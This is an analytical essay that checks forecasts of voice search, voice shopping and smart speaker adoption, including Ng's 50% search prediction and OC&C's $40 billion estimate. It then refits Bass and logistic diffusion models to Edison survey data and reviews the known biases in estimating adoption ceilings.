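Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the original forecast in September 2014. He expected that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images" and said that one in ten Baidu queries already came by speech (VentureBeat, 2014). This seems to have been the company's view too, since Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, gave the same estimate at its annual conference that year (China Internet Watch, 2014).

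The forecast was conditional on progress continuing at its current rate, according to a Fast Company interview with Ng the same month, quoted in Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019). Adviso, a Canadian marketing agency, says Baidu had launched voice search two years earlier, so voice had gained about 5 percentage points a year. Another five years at that pace would have taken it to 35%. The other 15 points would have had to come from images or faster growth.

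An S-curve could produce the faster growth. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a q of 0.44 a year rises from 10% to 50% in five years. That ceiling means that people would eventually speak or photograph every search. With a ceiling of 60% and the same q, the curve reaches only 39% in that time. Nothing suggests that Ng used such a curve, but anyone using one to defend the forecast would also need to justify the ceiling.

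Ng's forecast about voice and image searches changed as others repeated it. The investor Mary Meeker included it in the 2016 edition of *Internet Trends*, a widely read annual slide deck. According to Netimperative (2016), she kept image searches in the forecast but gave the date as 2020, although Ng's five years ended in September 2019. The Week's *Prepare for a future with fewer cars, search bars, and smartphones* then credited the forecast to Meeker and counted the five years from 2016. Bizibl's *Just say it*, an opinion piece for marketers, left out image searches and credited the forecast to comScore, an American firm that measures online audiences.

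comScore says it never published the claim. It told Clark, a search consultant who asked by email in January 2020, that the prediction was Ng's. The company's own summary of its research on voice, by Engleson (2017), in *The Future of Voice From Smartphones to Smart Speakers to Smart Homes*, lists adoption trends and the demographics of owners among its topics but contains no forecast for search. SISTRIX, a firm that sells search-analytics software, looked for the figure in comScore's study and didn't find it either. Microsoft's advertising business was still crediting comScore in June 2019.

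Dropping images from the forecast and applying it outside China both made it harder to meet. Clark notes that people in China have an extra reason to speak because typing Chinese on a phone is slow.

### What share of searches people spoke

The best check on Ng's version is a survey of the Chinese market by the state-run China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), *2019年中国网民搜索引擎使用情况研究报告* (2019). CNNIC telephoned 1,500 search users in June 2019, three months before Ng's five years were up. On phones, 96.6% of them searched by typing, 40.6% with images, which the popular version of the forecast left out, and 26.6% by voice.

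CNNIC counted people, while Ng had forecast a share of queries, but the survey still limits that share if everyone searches equally often. Voice and image users together made up at most 67% of searchers, assuming nobody used both. Even then, they would have had to do about three-quarters of their searches by voice or image to produce half of all queries. If every voice user also used image search, the combined group was only 41% of searchers and could not have produced half of all queries. Ng's forecast was therefore very probably too high, though the survey can't show by how much.

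Outside China, the most frequently quoted figure comes from Google. Sterling reports in *Google says 20 percent of mobile queries are voice searches* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in May 2016 that 20% of queries in its mobile app and on Android devices were voice searches. Pichai's figure excludes desktop computers. Search Engine Roundtable (2016) estimated that voice accounted for over 10 billion of Google's 100 billion monthly queries. It is also unclear whether the share was rising, since Sterling notes that Google's Eric Schmidt had claimed in 2010 that voice made up 25% of Android searches in the United States.

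According to SISTRIX, Google's 20% also includes commands to phone someone or set an alarm, which few people would call searches. Such commands could make up much of the total, because Google's *Five insights on voice technology* reports that requests to its voice assistant are 40 times more likely than ordinary searches to be about getting something done.

SISTRIX found no newer figure from Google by late 2019. It surveyed people in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States in December 2017 and November 2019, and found little growth in the use of voice assistants. *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020*, an article by the marketing agency ICS-digital, puts voice at about 13% of searches in 2019 "by some estimations" but gives no method.

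Pichai's 20% is therefore the best published measure of voice's share of queries, but it is a poor one because it dates from 2016, covers only mobile use and is inflated by commands. If the true share in 2020 was between 10% and 20%, the popular forecast was 2.5 to 5 times the actual figure.

### OC&C's $40 billion

In early 2018, the consultancy OC&C estimated that Americans had spent $1.8 billion through voice shopping in 2017 and would spend $40 billion in 2022. Voicebot's *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* gives the main inputs: 13% of US homes had a smart speaker, 36% of owners shopped with it, and each shopper spent $300 a year. OC&C expected ownership to reach 55% of homes by 2022.

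Reports differ on which countries the $40 billion covers. Fox Business' *Voice shopping sales to reach $40B by 2022* describes it as combined sales in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American edition of OC&C's *The talking shop* (2018) attributes all of it to the United States, where it would be 6% of online spending, and the British edition gives a separate $5 billion for the United Kingdom. OC&C's own pages are the better evidence, so the calculations below treat the $40 billion as US sales.

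The 2017 inputs roughly reproduce OC&C's figure of $1.8 billion. EIA counted 123.5 million homes in 2020, so 13% ownership gives 16.1 million homes with a speaker. If 36% of those homes spent $300 each, the total was $1.7 billion. The next table takes OC&C's ownership forecast as given and keeps the number of homes fixed.

| | 2017 | 2022 if only ownership grew | 2022 as OC&C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
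| Homes with a smart speaker | 16.1 million | 67.9 million | 67.9 million |
| Voice spending per owning home | $112 | $112 | $589 |
| Total voice spending | $1.8 billion | $7.6 billion | $40 billion |

Growth in ownership alone would multiply spending by 4.2. For total spending to grow 22-fold, as forecast, spending per owning home had to rise 5.3-fold in five years, or 39% a year. If the share of owners who shopped stayed at 36%, each shopper had to spend about $1,640 a year instead of $300. Even if every owner shopped, each had to spend $589 a year.

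If Fox Business is right that the $40 billion included $5 billion from the United Kingdom, the forecast still required spending per American home with a device to rise 4.6-fold. That demanding increase would be much the same if all $40 billion was American.

OC&C expected British habits to change more slowly. According to London Loves Business (2018), OC&C forecast that British voice shopping would grow from £0.2 billion to £3.5 billion, a factor of 17.5. Voicebot's article gives the figures as $200 million and $5 billion, a factor of 25, but the $200 million appears to be in pounds and mislabelled as dollars. OC&C expected ownership to rise from 10% to 48% of British homes, which implies that spending per owning home would grow 3.6-fold.

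The starting point was also doubtful. According to Voicebot's article, Edison and NPR had found that only 22% of people had tried voice shopping, and Voicebot's own survey had found that 23% of smart speaker owners had made a purchase at least once. Replacing OC&C's 36% with 22% cuts the 2017 market to about $1.1 billion. Reaching $40 billion would then require 38-fold growth.

*Voice Commerce in Retail*, a paper from the IT services company TCS, says that forecasts of this kind were based on adoption rates for smart speakers and on consumers' stated wish to shop with them. Adobe's forecast of ownership also relied on stated plans, and it was too high. A stated wish to shop by voice is probably an even less reliable predictor, because a shopper has to act on it many times a year.

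### How many owners bought anything

According to Retail Dive, the research firm eMarketer forecast in mid-2019 that 23.6 million Americans would buy something through a smart speaker in 2020, but later cut this to 21.6 million. It still expected 23.5 million buyers in 2021, about a year later than it had first forecast.

At OC&C's figure of $300 each, 23.5 million buyers would spend $7.1 billion a year, and it would take 133 million buyers to reach $40 billion. Statista's *Number of smart speaker mobile commerce users in the United States* forecasts over 33 million users for 2022, but that includes people who only researched a product or added something to a basket. Even if all of them had bought something, each would have needed to spend about $1,200 to reach $40 billion. These figures are forecasts of buyers, not records of sales, so they can't show exactly how far off OC&C was, but they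 suggest its forecast was too high by a factor of four or more, unless spending per buyer rose sharply.

The share of owners who bought things with their devices doesn't seem to have risen much. eMarketer's figure for 2020 was 26% of smart speaker users. Retail Dive also cites a Visa-sponsored PYMNTS survey that found 28% of voice device owners buying with them in 2018. These figures look fairly close to the 22% and 23% from Edison and Voicebot, though the surveys asked different questions.

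Amazon's own records may have shown far fewer buyers. In August 2018 the technology news site The Information, citing two people briefed on internal figures, reported that about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought something by voice so far that year, and that about 90% of those buyers had not tried it again. Adviso's article also describes almost nobody buying by voice with Alexa, but it mentions the same 90%, so it is probably repeating the leaked figures.

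The gap between 2% and more than 20% is too wide to be sampling error. Part of it comes from timing, because the leaked figure covered about seven months, while some of the surveys asked whether people had ever bought anything. Some owners may also have counted adding an item to a shopping list as a purchase. If 2% is closer to the truth, and each buyer spent OC&C's figure of $300, sales across the 16.1 million homes that owned a device in 2017 would have been less than $100 million.

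Business Insider reported in November 2022 that Amazon's devices unit, which makes the Echo, was on course to lose about $10 billion that year. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, put the unit's losses at more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. These losses are weak evidence that voice shopping failed, though many people took them as proof, because the unit also made Kindles and Fire TV sticks and spent heavily on development. Even the full $40 billion of sales that OC&C forecast would have earned retailers only $2 billion a year at an assumed profit of 5%, well below the unit's average annual loss of $5 billion.

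### From ownership to use

A Bass model of smart speakers covers only one part of OC&C's forecast. Total spending is the product of four quantities:

spending = m × F(t) × s(t) × v(t)

Here m × F(t) is the number of homes that own a speaker by time t, s(t) is the share of owners who shop with it, and v(t) is each shopper's yearly spending. The Bass equation does not include s(t) or v(t).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and shows how much each part contributes to the forecast growth. The logarithm of the 22-fold rise is 3.10, of which ownership contributes 1.44 and shopping habits contribute 1.66. More than half of the growth therefore comes from shopping habits, which a model of first adoption cannot predict. Replacing OC&C's 55% ownership with the 36% that EIA found in 2024 would lower the forecast only to about $26 billion.

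Use can also change as ownership spreads, because later owners differ from earlier ones. OC&C found that people aged 18 to 39 did 70% of voice shopping but were 40% of the population, and that shoppers were more likely than average to be well off and to have children at home. If the 51.8 million homes that OC&C expected to become owners by 2022 each spent half as much by voice as the first 16.1 million, total spending would be $4.7 billion instead of the $7.6 billion in the table. Owners might also spend more as they got used to the device, so a forecaster has to assume that spending per home will rise or fall without being certain which.

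What people use a device for matters as much as how often they use it, but the Bass model counts an owner who plays music every day and has never bought anything as a full adopter. eMarketer expected 81% of smart speaker users to listen to audio in 2020 and 78% to ask questions, about three times the share expected to buy anything. Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News*, which drew on research in homes as well as surveys, found that most use was basic and that more complex tasks often frustrated people. eMarketer analyst Victoria Petrock explained in Retail Dive that buyers can't see the product unless the speaker has a screen, so most purchases were repeat orders or things that needed no inspection.

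Finally, some people try a feature once and stop. Suppose 5 million people make their first voice purchase each year, and 10% of them keep buying every year after that, in line with the leaked Amazon figure. After four years, 20 million people have bought something by voice, but only 6.5 million buy that way in the fourth year. A Bass curve could fit the 20 million and still overstate the number of current buyers about threefold. Versions of the model that let adopters stop need data on how many stop, but most smart speaker surveys asked only whether people owned a speaker.

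## Refitting the Bass model to ten years of smart speaker surveys

Edison Research's surveys can test the Bass model, which the industry forecasts could not. Early each year since 2017, Edison has measured smart speaker ownership among Americans aged 12 and over. Ownership was 7% in 2017, then 18%, 23%, 27%, 33%, 35%, 36%, 34%, 35% and, in 2026, 39%. A Bass model fitted to the first few results can give a 2026 forecast that is absurd, far too low or almost exactly right, depending on how the forecaster treats imitation and on the result one survey happened to give.

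### Bass's regression

Let N be the share of people who own a speaker, so that N = mF. Multiplying the Bass equation f = (1 − F)(p + qF) by the ceiling m gives the yearly rise in ownership:

rise = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

Bass estimated p, q and m by regressing each period's sales on the previous cumulative total and its square. The same regression works for survey data if the rise in ownership replaces sales and the previous ownership level, N, replaces the cumulative total. The ceiling, m, is the value of N at which the fitted rise reaches zero, and q is −m times the coefficient on N². That coefficient must therefore be negative for q to be positive.

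By early 2020 there were three yearly rises to work with: 11 points from a level of 7%, 5 points from 18%, and 4 points from 23%. A regression with three coefficients passes exactly through three points, and the result is

rise = 17.54 − 1.085N + 0.0216N²

The squared term has the wrong sign. With any positive ceiling, it would make q negative, so each new owner would discourage other people from buying. The fitted equation has no ceiling, because the annual rise in ownership falls to a minimum of 3.9 points when 25% of people own a speaker and then increases without limit. Running the equation forward from 27% in 2020 gives 121% ownership in 2026.

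More data make the result less absurd, but ten years of surveys are compatible with both no imitation and an ordinary amount of it. With all nine rises up to 2026, the coefficient on N² is still positive, at 0.0013, but its standard error is about 0.009. A q of 0.38, close to the average for past products, would require a coefficient of about −0.010 with a ceiling of 38%, which is only 1.3 standard errors from the estimate.

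The timing of the surveys explains much of this. In the Bass model, imitation shows up as growth that speeds up before it slows down. The first yearly rise in Edison's series is the largest, so any acceleration happened mostly before the series began.

### Fits without imitation

The simplest way out is to set q to zero, which leaves

rise = p(m − N)

In this version of the model, a fixed fraction p of the eventual owners who don't yet have a speaker buy one each year. Growth is fastest at launch, so the curve has no S shape, but the model can be fitted with just a straight line and always gives a usable ceiling with these data. The table shows the results of refitting it each year using only the readings available by then. The forecasts for 2026 start from the latest of those readings and apply the equation once for each remaining year.

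| Data up to | Owners | Rise in points | Fitted p per year | Fitted ceiling | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | | | | |
| 2018 | 18% | 11 | | | |
| 2019 | 23% | 5 | 0.55 | 27.2% | 27% |
| 2020 | 27% | 4 | 0.46 | 30.6% | 31% |
| 2021 | 33% | 6 | 0.30 | 40.7% | 39% |
| 2022 | 35% | 2 | 0.30 | 40.0% | 39% |
| 2023 | 36% | 1 | 0.32 | 39.2% | 38% |
| 2024 | 34% | −2 | 0.36 | 36.2% | 35% |
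| 2025 | 35% | 1 | 0.36 | 36.3% | 35% |
| 2026 | 39% | 4 | 0.33 | 38.4% | |

A forecaster fitting the model in 2020 would have predicted about 31% for 2026, more than 8 points too low. A year later, the same method would have given 39%, correct to within half a point. The only new data point was the 2021 reading of 33%, which raised the fitted ceiling by 10 points.

The fit from 2021 is less accurate for the years in between. It gives 38.0% for 2024 and 38.8% for 2025, about 4 points above the 34% and 35% that Edison found. The fit from 2020 gives 30.3% and 30.5%, about 4 points too low. In January 2025, the two forecasts would have looked about equally good.

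Later forecasts were not reliably better. The 2024 and 2025 fits had more data and much shorter horizons, but both missed the 2026 reading by about 4 percentage points. The 2026 fit puts the ceiling at 38.4%, slightly below the share of people who already own a speaker. This can happen because the regression treats part of the latest reading as noise.

### Sampling error and changes in the survey

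Some of the readings are noisy enough to change the forecast completely. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2020* (2020) reports telephone interviews with 1,502 people. For a simple random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error on 27% is about 2.2 points either way. The 2021 survey had 1,507 respondents, according to RedTech's *Media Usage Stats Available With The Infinite Dial 2021* (2021), so the margin on 33% is about 2.4 points. The true margins are probably somewhat wider because Edison weighted its samples to match the population.

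Moving either reading by 2 points, well within its margin, has a large effect:

| Reading changed | Fitted ceiling | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: 25% instead of 27% | 26.7% | 27% |
| 2020: 29% instead of 27% | 36.9% | 36% |
| 2021: 31% instead of 33% | 35.0% | 35% |
| 2021: 35% instead of 33% | 50.2% | 46% |

The first two rows use data up to 2020, and the others use data up to 2021. With a slightly different sample, the 2020 forecast would have missed the 2026 reading by only 3 points, and the 2021 forecast would have been 7 points too high.

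Such differences do occur between Edison surveys. NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report Winter 2019* (2020) found that 24% of adults owned a smart speaker at the turn of the year, weeks before the main survey found 27%. Edison Research (2020) put the main survey's margin of error at 3.1 points, so the two results are compatible. Using 24% as the 2020 reading lowers the fitted ceiling from 31% to 25%. Pew Research Center's June 2019 result of 25% doesn't favour either figure, because it is halfway between Edison's readings for early 2019 and early 2020.

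Other differences between Edison's surveys are too large to be sampling error. Media Confidential's *Alexa Devices Dominate Smart Speaker Ownership* (2021) reports 40% ownership in 2021 from Edison's Share of Ear study, 7 points above the main series. Radio Online describes a series that rose from 7% in 2017 to 33% in 2019 and 40% in early 2021, then stalled. By that measure, ownership in 2021 had already reached the ceiling estimated by fitting the model to the main series.

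The method of the main series also changed over time, in ways that affect both ends of it:

- The 7% for 2017 counts people who owned an Amazon Alexa or Google Home device, according to Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2017* (2017). The 18% for 2018 counts people living in a household with at least one smart speaker, as HispanicAd's *The Infinite Dial 2018* (2018) reports.
- In 2024 the sample fell to 1,086 people, and Edison added an online panel to reach more 12- to 17-year-olds (Edison Research's *Infinite Dial 2024* (2024) gives the details).
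- In 2025 Edison interviewed 5,020 people, four-fifths of them online, according to Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2025* (2025).
- In 2026 the whole survey of 2,050 people was online. Edison Research's *U.S. Podcast and Online Audio Consumption Reach Record Highs* (2026) explains that about half came from a panel recruited at random. The other half did not come from a random sample.

If the narrower wording in 2017 missed some owners, part of the 11-point rise the next year came from the change in wording. If the true figure for 2017 were 10%, the fit to data up to 2020 would have a ceiling of 35% instead of 31%.

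The fall from 36% to 34% in 2024 could be sampling error, since the margin of error on the smaller sample was nearly 3 points. The rise from 35% to 39% in 2026 is larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of those sizes, but it coincided with the move to an all-online survey, and a month later Pew found that only 35% of adults had a speaker. If 35% is the better figure for 2026, the fit from 2021 was 4.4 points too high and the fit from 2020 was 4.5 points too low. The apparent success of the 2021 forecast therefore depends on the 2026 reading as well as the 2021 one.

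A small change in who is counted can reverse the sign of q. NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022* (2022) gives ownership among adults as 16, 18, 21, 27, 32 and 35% for 2017 to 2022. Growth speeds up and then slows, as in an S-curve. Bass's regression now gives a q of 1.9 a year and a ceiling of 35%, but p is negative, which means adoption could never start from zero. The negative p is partly due to the early figures. The 16% probably dates from the end of 2017, since Podnews' *One in Six Americans Now Owns a Voice-Activated Smart Speaker* reports the same share then. If so, the 2-point rise to 2018 covers much less than a year.

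### Adding the launch to the data

The missing start of the curve suggests another repair. With the Echo on sale only since November 2014, ownership in January 2015 was close to zero. The regression needs one reading a year, which means that a forecaster also has to assume a figure for January 2016. With 2% for that year, the full Bass regression gives sensible signs for all its coefficients:

| Data up to | p per year | q per year | Fitted ceiling | Latest reading |
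|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.11 | 1.36 | 24.9% | 27% |
| 2021 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 32.4% | 33% |
| 2026 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 36.3% | 39% |

The assumed 2% matters little, since using 1% instead changes the 2020 ceiling by only 0.1 points. But the ceiling is below the latest reading in every row. In 2020 this model would have forecast a fall in ownership from 27% to about 25%, just before ownership rose to 33%. The fit from 2021 gives about 32% for 2026, nearly 7 points too low. Adding the launch makes the coefficients more plausible but the best forecast less accurate.

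### Borrowing p and q from past products

A forecaster could have used the average values from past products, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, instead of estimating them from a few noisy readings. The forecaster would then have needed the survey only to estimate the ceiling.

In January 2019 the Echo had been on sale for about 4.2 years. With the average coefficients, 25% of eventual owners should have bought a speaker by then. Edison found that 23% of the population owned one, and dividing 23% by that 25% gives a ceiling of about 91%. The same curve gives 75% ownership in January 2025, the figure Loup Ventures forecast for that year. The match may be a coincidence, but a textbook use of the Bass model could have produced the same large error.

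The fit without imitation, using data up to the same month, gives 27% for 2025, which is 48 points lower than the fit with imitation. Edison found 35%, much closer to the lower forecast.

Waiting for later surveys would have improved the forecast only slowly. Repeating the calculation with the 2020 reading lowers the ceiling from 91% to 77%, and using the 2021 reading lowers it to 72%. Those ceilings imply 67% and 63% ownership in 2026, still far above 39%.

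This comparison unfairly favours the version without imitation. Nothing in the data available in 2019 or 2020 showed that q was zero, and the standard advice would have been to expect some imitation. A forecaster who got the wrong sign on the squared term in 2020 could reasonably have borrowed q from past products instead of dropping it. The almost perfect forecast from 2021 is weak evidence that the model forecasts well, because it depends on dropping q, which looks like a good choice mainly in hindsight.

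### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Better surveys would not have solved the whole problem. Two logistic curves show why. Both start at 2% of the population. One has a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate k of 0.75 a year, and the other has a ceiling of 30% and a k of 0.807. (In a logistic curve, k is the same thing as q.)

| Years after the start | Ceiling 100%, k = 0.75 | Ceiling 30%, k = 0.807 |
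|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| 6 | 65% | 27% |

After two years, the curves are half a percentage point apart. At that level of adoption, a survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and reducing the margin to the size of the gap would require a sample of about 13,000. Four years later, nearly two-thirds of people have adopted one product, while adoption of the other has almost stopped growing.

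The reason is in the equation for logistic growth:

growth per year = kN(1 − N/m)

The ceiling appears only in the last factor. While N is small compared with m, that factor is close to 1 whatever the ceiling is, and a slightly higher k makes up for the small remaining difference. A forecaster can estimate the ceiling from the data only once growth has slowed noticeably below its early rate. By then, several of the years for which a forecast would have been most useful have passed.

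Smartphone and smart speaker ownership grew at similar rates at first, then diverged. Podnews describes smart speaker adoption as keeping pace with that of smartphones, reporting that 14% of Americans owned a smartphone about three years after the first iPhone and 16% owned a smart speaker three years after the first Echo. In Edison's later surveys, 61% of people owned a smartphone in early 2014, about six and a half years after the iPhone, but 35% owned a smart speaker in early 2022, more than seven years after the Echo.

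### How the estimates drift as data arrive

The instability in the smart speaker fits is a known property of the Bass model. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, noted that the estimated ceiling in published studies is often close to the number of adopters at the last observation. If a product had reached 20% of households when the data ended, the model would tend to estimate a ceiling not far above 20%.

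To measure this, they took twelve innovations and refitted the model as later observations came in. On average, when observed penetration rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10%, and p rose by about 15%. (These are relative changes, so a 10% rise in penetration might be from 20% to 22%.)

Such drift can appear even when the Bass model is correct. Van den Bulte and Lilien found drift of about the same size in data simulated from a Bass model. They attribute it to ill-conditioning, which means that the data contain too little information to separate the model's parameters, so many combinations of p, q and m fit almost equally well. Drift could also mean that the model is wrong, because the population may grow, prices may fall, or later buyers may differ from earlier ones.

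The simulations also showed that, in conditions typical of marketing studies, the method could underestimate the ceiling and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. The size of the bias depended on the noise in the data, the number of observations, and how far the product was from its ceiling.

The smart speaker fits that include the launch follow much of this pattern. Between 2021 and 2026, Edison's survey figure rose by 18% in relative terms. The average relationship would imply a ceiling 9% higher and a q 18% lower. In the refits, the ceiling rose by 12% and q fell by 24%. The changes between 2020 and 2021 were much larger than the averages imply, and p hardly changed over the whole period, but averages over twelve products are unlikely to match a single short series closely.

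The drift can also run the other way. Bemmaor and Lee (2002) examined the question in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, using simulated data and twelve real data sets. They used a more general curve that contains the Bass model as a special case:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt))^α

When α is 1, this is the Bass curve, with b equal to p + q and β equal to q/p. The general curve comes from assuming that people differ in their inclination to buy. They differ more when α is lower, and an α below 1 gives a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model.

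When the data had a longer tail than the Bass model, the estimates of the ceiling and p fell as observations were added, and q rose. When the tail was shorter, the ceiling and p rose and q fell, as in the earlier study. A forecaster therefore can't correct an early ceiling estimate by always raising it, because whether the estimate will rise or fall depends on the tail, which hasn't been observed yet.

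In the smart speaker fits without imitation, the estimated ceiling rose from 27% to 41%, then fell to 36% by 2024. The fall is poor evidence of a long tail of late adopters, although it resembles the reversed drift. Bemmaor and Lee's result concerns the full Bass model, and much of the fall comes from the low survey figure for 2024. If that figure had been 36% instead of 34%, the estimated ceiling would have been 38%.

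The two studies give little support for using a more flexible curve as a remedy. Van Den Bulte and Lilien tried richer models on six innovations and found that the estimates drifted more. Bemmaor and Lee's general curve forecast real data better than the Bass model one period ahead, but its accuracy worsened faster at two and three periods. In some of their simulations, its parameters drifted more than those of the Bass model even though the data came from the general curve. An extra parameter makes it easier for the curve to fit the noise in a short series.

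### How large the bias can be, and a correction

Estimates made nearer the launch can be off by much more than the 20% bias that Van Den Bulte and Lilien report. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on energy forecasting, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated logistic growth with a known ceiling, a growth rate of 0.3 a year and 50 yearly observations. He ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of many stopping points along the curve, each time estimating the ceiling from the observations up to that point.

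He compared two methods of estimation. One uses a transformation that Fisher and Pry introduced for S-curves. If Y is the observed level and L the ceiling (m in the Bass model), a logistic curve becomes a straight line in time t:

ln(Y / (L − Y)) = k(t − t₀)

t₀ is the date of the inflection point. The straight-line method tries different values of L and keeps the one that makes the transformed data lie closest to a straight line. The direct method fits the S-curve to the untransformed levels. The random errors in the simulation had a constant size on the transformed scale, which suited the straight-line method but not the direct one.

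When the observations stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the results were:

| Method | Median estimate, relative to the true ceiling | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Direct fit | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

The direct method has the better median but is almost useless in any single case. For a product that will eventually reach 40% of households, it could easily estimate a ceiling of 8%, or of 800% if the method allows ceilings above 100%. A few huge estimates also pull the average forecast far above the truth, even though the median is too low, so the forecasts can look optimistic or pessimistic depending on which of the two the forecaster reports.

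The straight-line method's estimates vary less, but they are consistently too low. At the 5% mark, the true inflection point was ten years away, but the median estimate was seven. Forecasts based on the median estimates followed the true curve until adoption reached about 20% of the ceiling, then fell behind. Estimates of the growth rate showed little bias, since the early slope of the curve determines it fairly well. Estimates of the ceiling remained biased until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve, and this bias also appeared with Gompertz curves and other kinds of random error.

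Wagenvoort suggests this bias helps explain why forecasters have often underestimated solar power and electric vehicles. It can't explain the smart speaker forecasts of 55% and 75%, which were too high.

His correction uses the fact that the growth rate and the amount of noise are easier to estimate than the ceiling. It has four steps:

1. Fit the curve by the straight-line method.
2. Simulate many artificial curves with the estimated growth rate and noise but with a known ceiling. Cut them off at different stages, refit each one, and record the average ratio of the estimated to the true ceiling at each stage.
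3. Find the stage that best matches the real data, by comparing the time between the last observation and the estimated inflection point.
4. Divide the original ceiling by the average ratio for that stage, then re-estimate the other parameters with the new ceiling.

If the fitted ceiling is 20% and fitted ceilings in the matching simulations average 0.4 times the true ceiling, the corrected ceiling is 20% divided by 0.4, or 50%. In the simulations that stopped at 5% of the curve, the median corrected estimate was about equal to the true value, and the middle half of estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value. That range is nearly twice as wide as before the correction. The correction removes most of the bias, but the estimates remain imprecise because the data contain too little information about the ceiling.

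The correction also depends on conditions that real adoption data may not meet. It works less well when the noise is twice the level in the main simulations, and worse still when there are only 20 observations. The noise must scale with the curve, because if the errors have a fixed size in the original units, the forecaster can't simulate matching curves without already knowing the ceiling.

Wagenvoort's own examples are outside the range where the method performed well. He applied it to electric vehicles with 15 yearly observations and about four times the noise of the main simulations, and forecast that they would make up about 70% of new car sales in 2030, up from about 20% in 2024. It is too early to score that forecast, and he presents it as an illustration of the method. (He tests a different method on real technologies elsewhere in the thesis.)

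Edison's smart speaker series would be an even harder case because it has at most ten readings, and their sampling error is not proportional to the curve. The correction also addresses a different problem, the bias in fits made early in adoption. By January 2018, ownership had reached 18%, nearly half of the highest level Edison has found since. In the simulations, which had 50 observations, most of the bias had disappeared before that stage. The fitted ceilings still ranged from 27% to 41% over the next three years because each fit used only two to four yearly increases.

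## Forecasting smart speakers in India from earlier products

When smart speakers have only just gone on sale in a country, a forecaster has even less data than Edison's early surveys provided and must base most of the adoption curve on other products. Tiwari, Jain and Jain (2022) did this for India in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Smart Speakers in the Indian Market* and predicted that total sales would peak around 2023 to 2027. The research firms did not name a model behind their forecasts, but this forecast came from a diffusion model, so its success or failure will be evidence about the method.

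Amazon brought the Echo to India in the last quarter of 2017, according to Electronics For You's *Online Channel Dominated Smart Speaker Sales in India*. Tiwari and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that estimating a diffusion model takes at least six to ten years of data, and India had fewer than five when their paper came out in July 2022. So they used "look-alike analysis", estimating the models' parameters from the sales of analogues, earlier products that resemble the new one. They forecast Indian sales with Bass, Gompertz and logistic curves and concluded that the Bass model gave the best predictions.

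The evidence for that preference is limited. The paper's main prediction is the date of the peak, but the predicted peak still lay ahead or had barely begun, so nobody could yet check which of the three curves dated it best. Tiwari and colleagues also checked their results against parameter estimates from the literature. Agreement would show that the borrowed values are typical of new products, but not that they suit India.

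### Whether Indian sales have peaked

IDC counted 753,000 smart speakers shipped in India in 2018 (*India Smart Speakers Market Touches a New High in 2018*, 2019). The Indian research firm techARC found that annual shipments first passed a million in 2020 (TechRadar, *Smart Speakers shipments cross 1 million in India for the first time*). Six weeks before the end of that year, techARC had forecast just over 750,000 for the year (The Hitavada, 2020), which was about a quarter too low.

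Sales for later years can be estimated from Euromonitor's *Portable Players in India* (2023), which gives total sales of portable players (speakers, e-readers and music players) and each brand's share. The table shows the combined share of Amazon Echo, Google Home, Xiaomi and Apple's HomePod.

| Year | Portable players sold | Share of the four brands | Implied smart speaker sales |
|---|---|---|---|
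| 2020 | 1.93 million | 46.6% | 0.90 million |
| 2021 | 1.86 million | 51.5% | 0.96 million |
| 2022 | 1.88 million | 54.9% | 1.03 million |
| 2023 | 1.94 million | 56.7% | 1.10 million |

The estimates are rough because some Xiaomi speakers may have no voice assistant, other brands also sell smart speakers, and the figures come from a sample report in which Euromonitor warns that some data have been changed. But the 2020 estimate is close to techARC's count, and the estimates grow by about 7% a year with no sign of a peak by 2023.

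Sales probably kept rising after that. Euromonitor's *Portable Players in India* (2025) says smart speakers drove the growth of wireless speakers in 2024, and a later edition reports strong growth in 2025, all of it due to wireless speakers. Worldwide shipments were already falling in 2024, which TechInsights' *Q4 2024 Smart Speaker Results* attributes partly to saturation in the United States, China and parts of Western Europe.

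It is therefore too early to judge the forecast. Sales almost certainly did not peak in 2023 and probably did not in 2024, which leaves 2025 to 2027. A peak in 2027 could not be confirmed until sales fell in 2028. In its 2023 report, Euromonitor expected sales of all wireless speakers to rise every year to 2028. If smart speaker sales do the same, the forecast put the peak too early. Even then, first purchases could have peaked within the forecast period, because total sales include replacements and second speakers.

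A success would also be weak evidence for the method, because the window is five years wide. The average p and q from past products give a peak 6.2 years after launch, or early 2024 for India. A forecaster who used those averages and knew only India's launch date would also have predicted a peak inside the window.

### Choosing analogues and setting the ceiling

Forecasters usually choose several earlier products, fit a Bass curve to each and average their p and q. They estimate the ceiling separately, because two products can spread at the same pace to very different levels. Lilien and colleagues recommend a survey of long-term purchase intentions for this estimate. Other forecasters use demographic data or managers' judgement.

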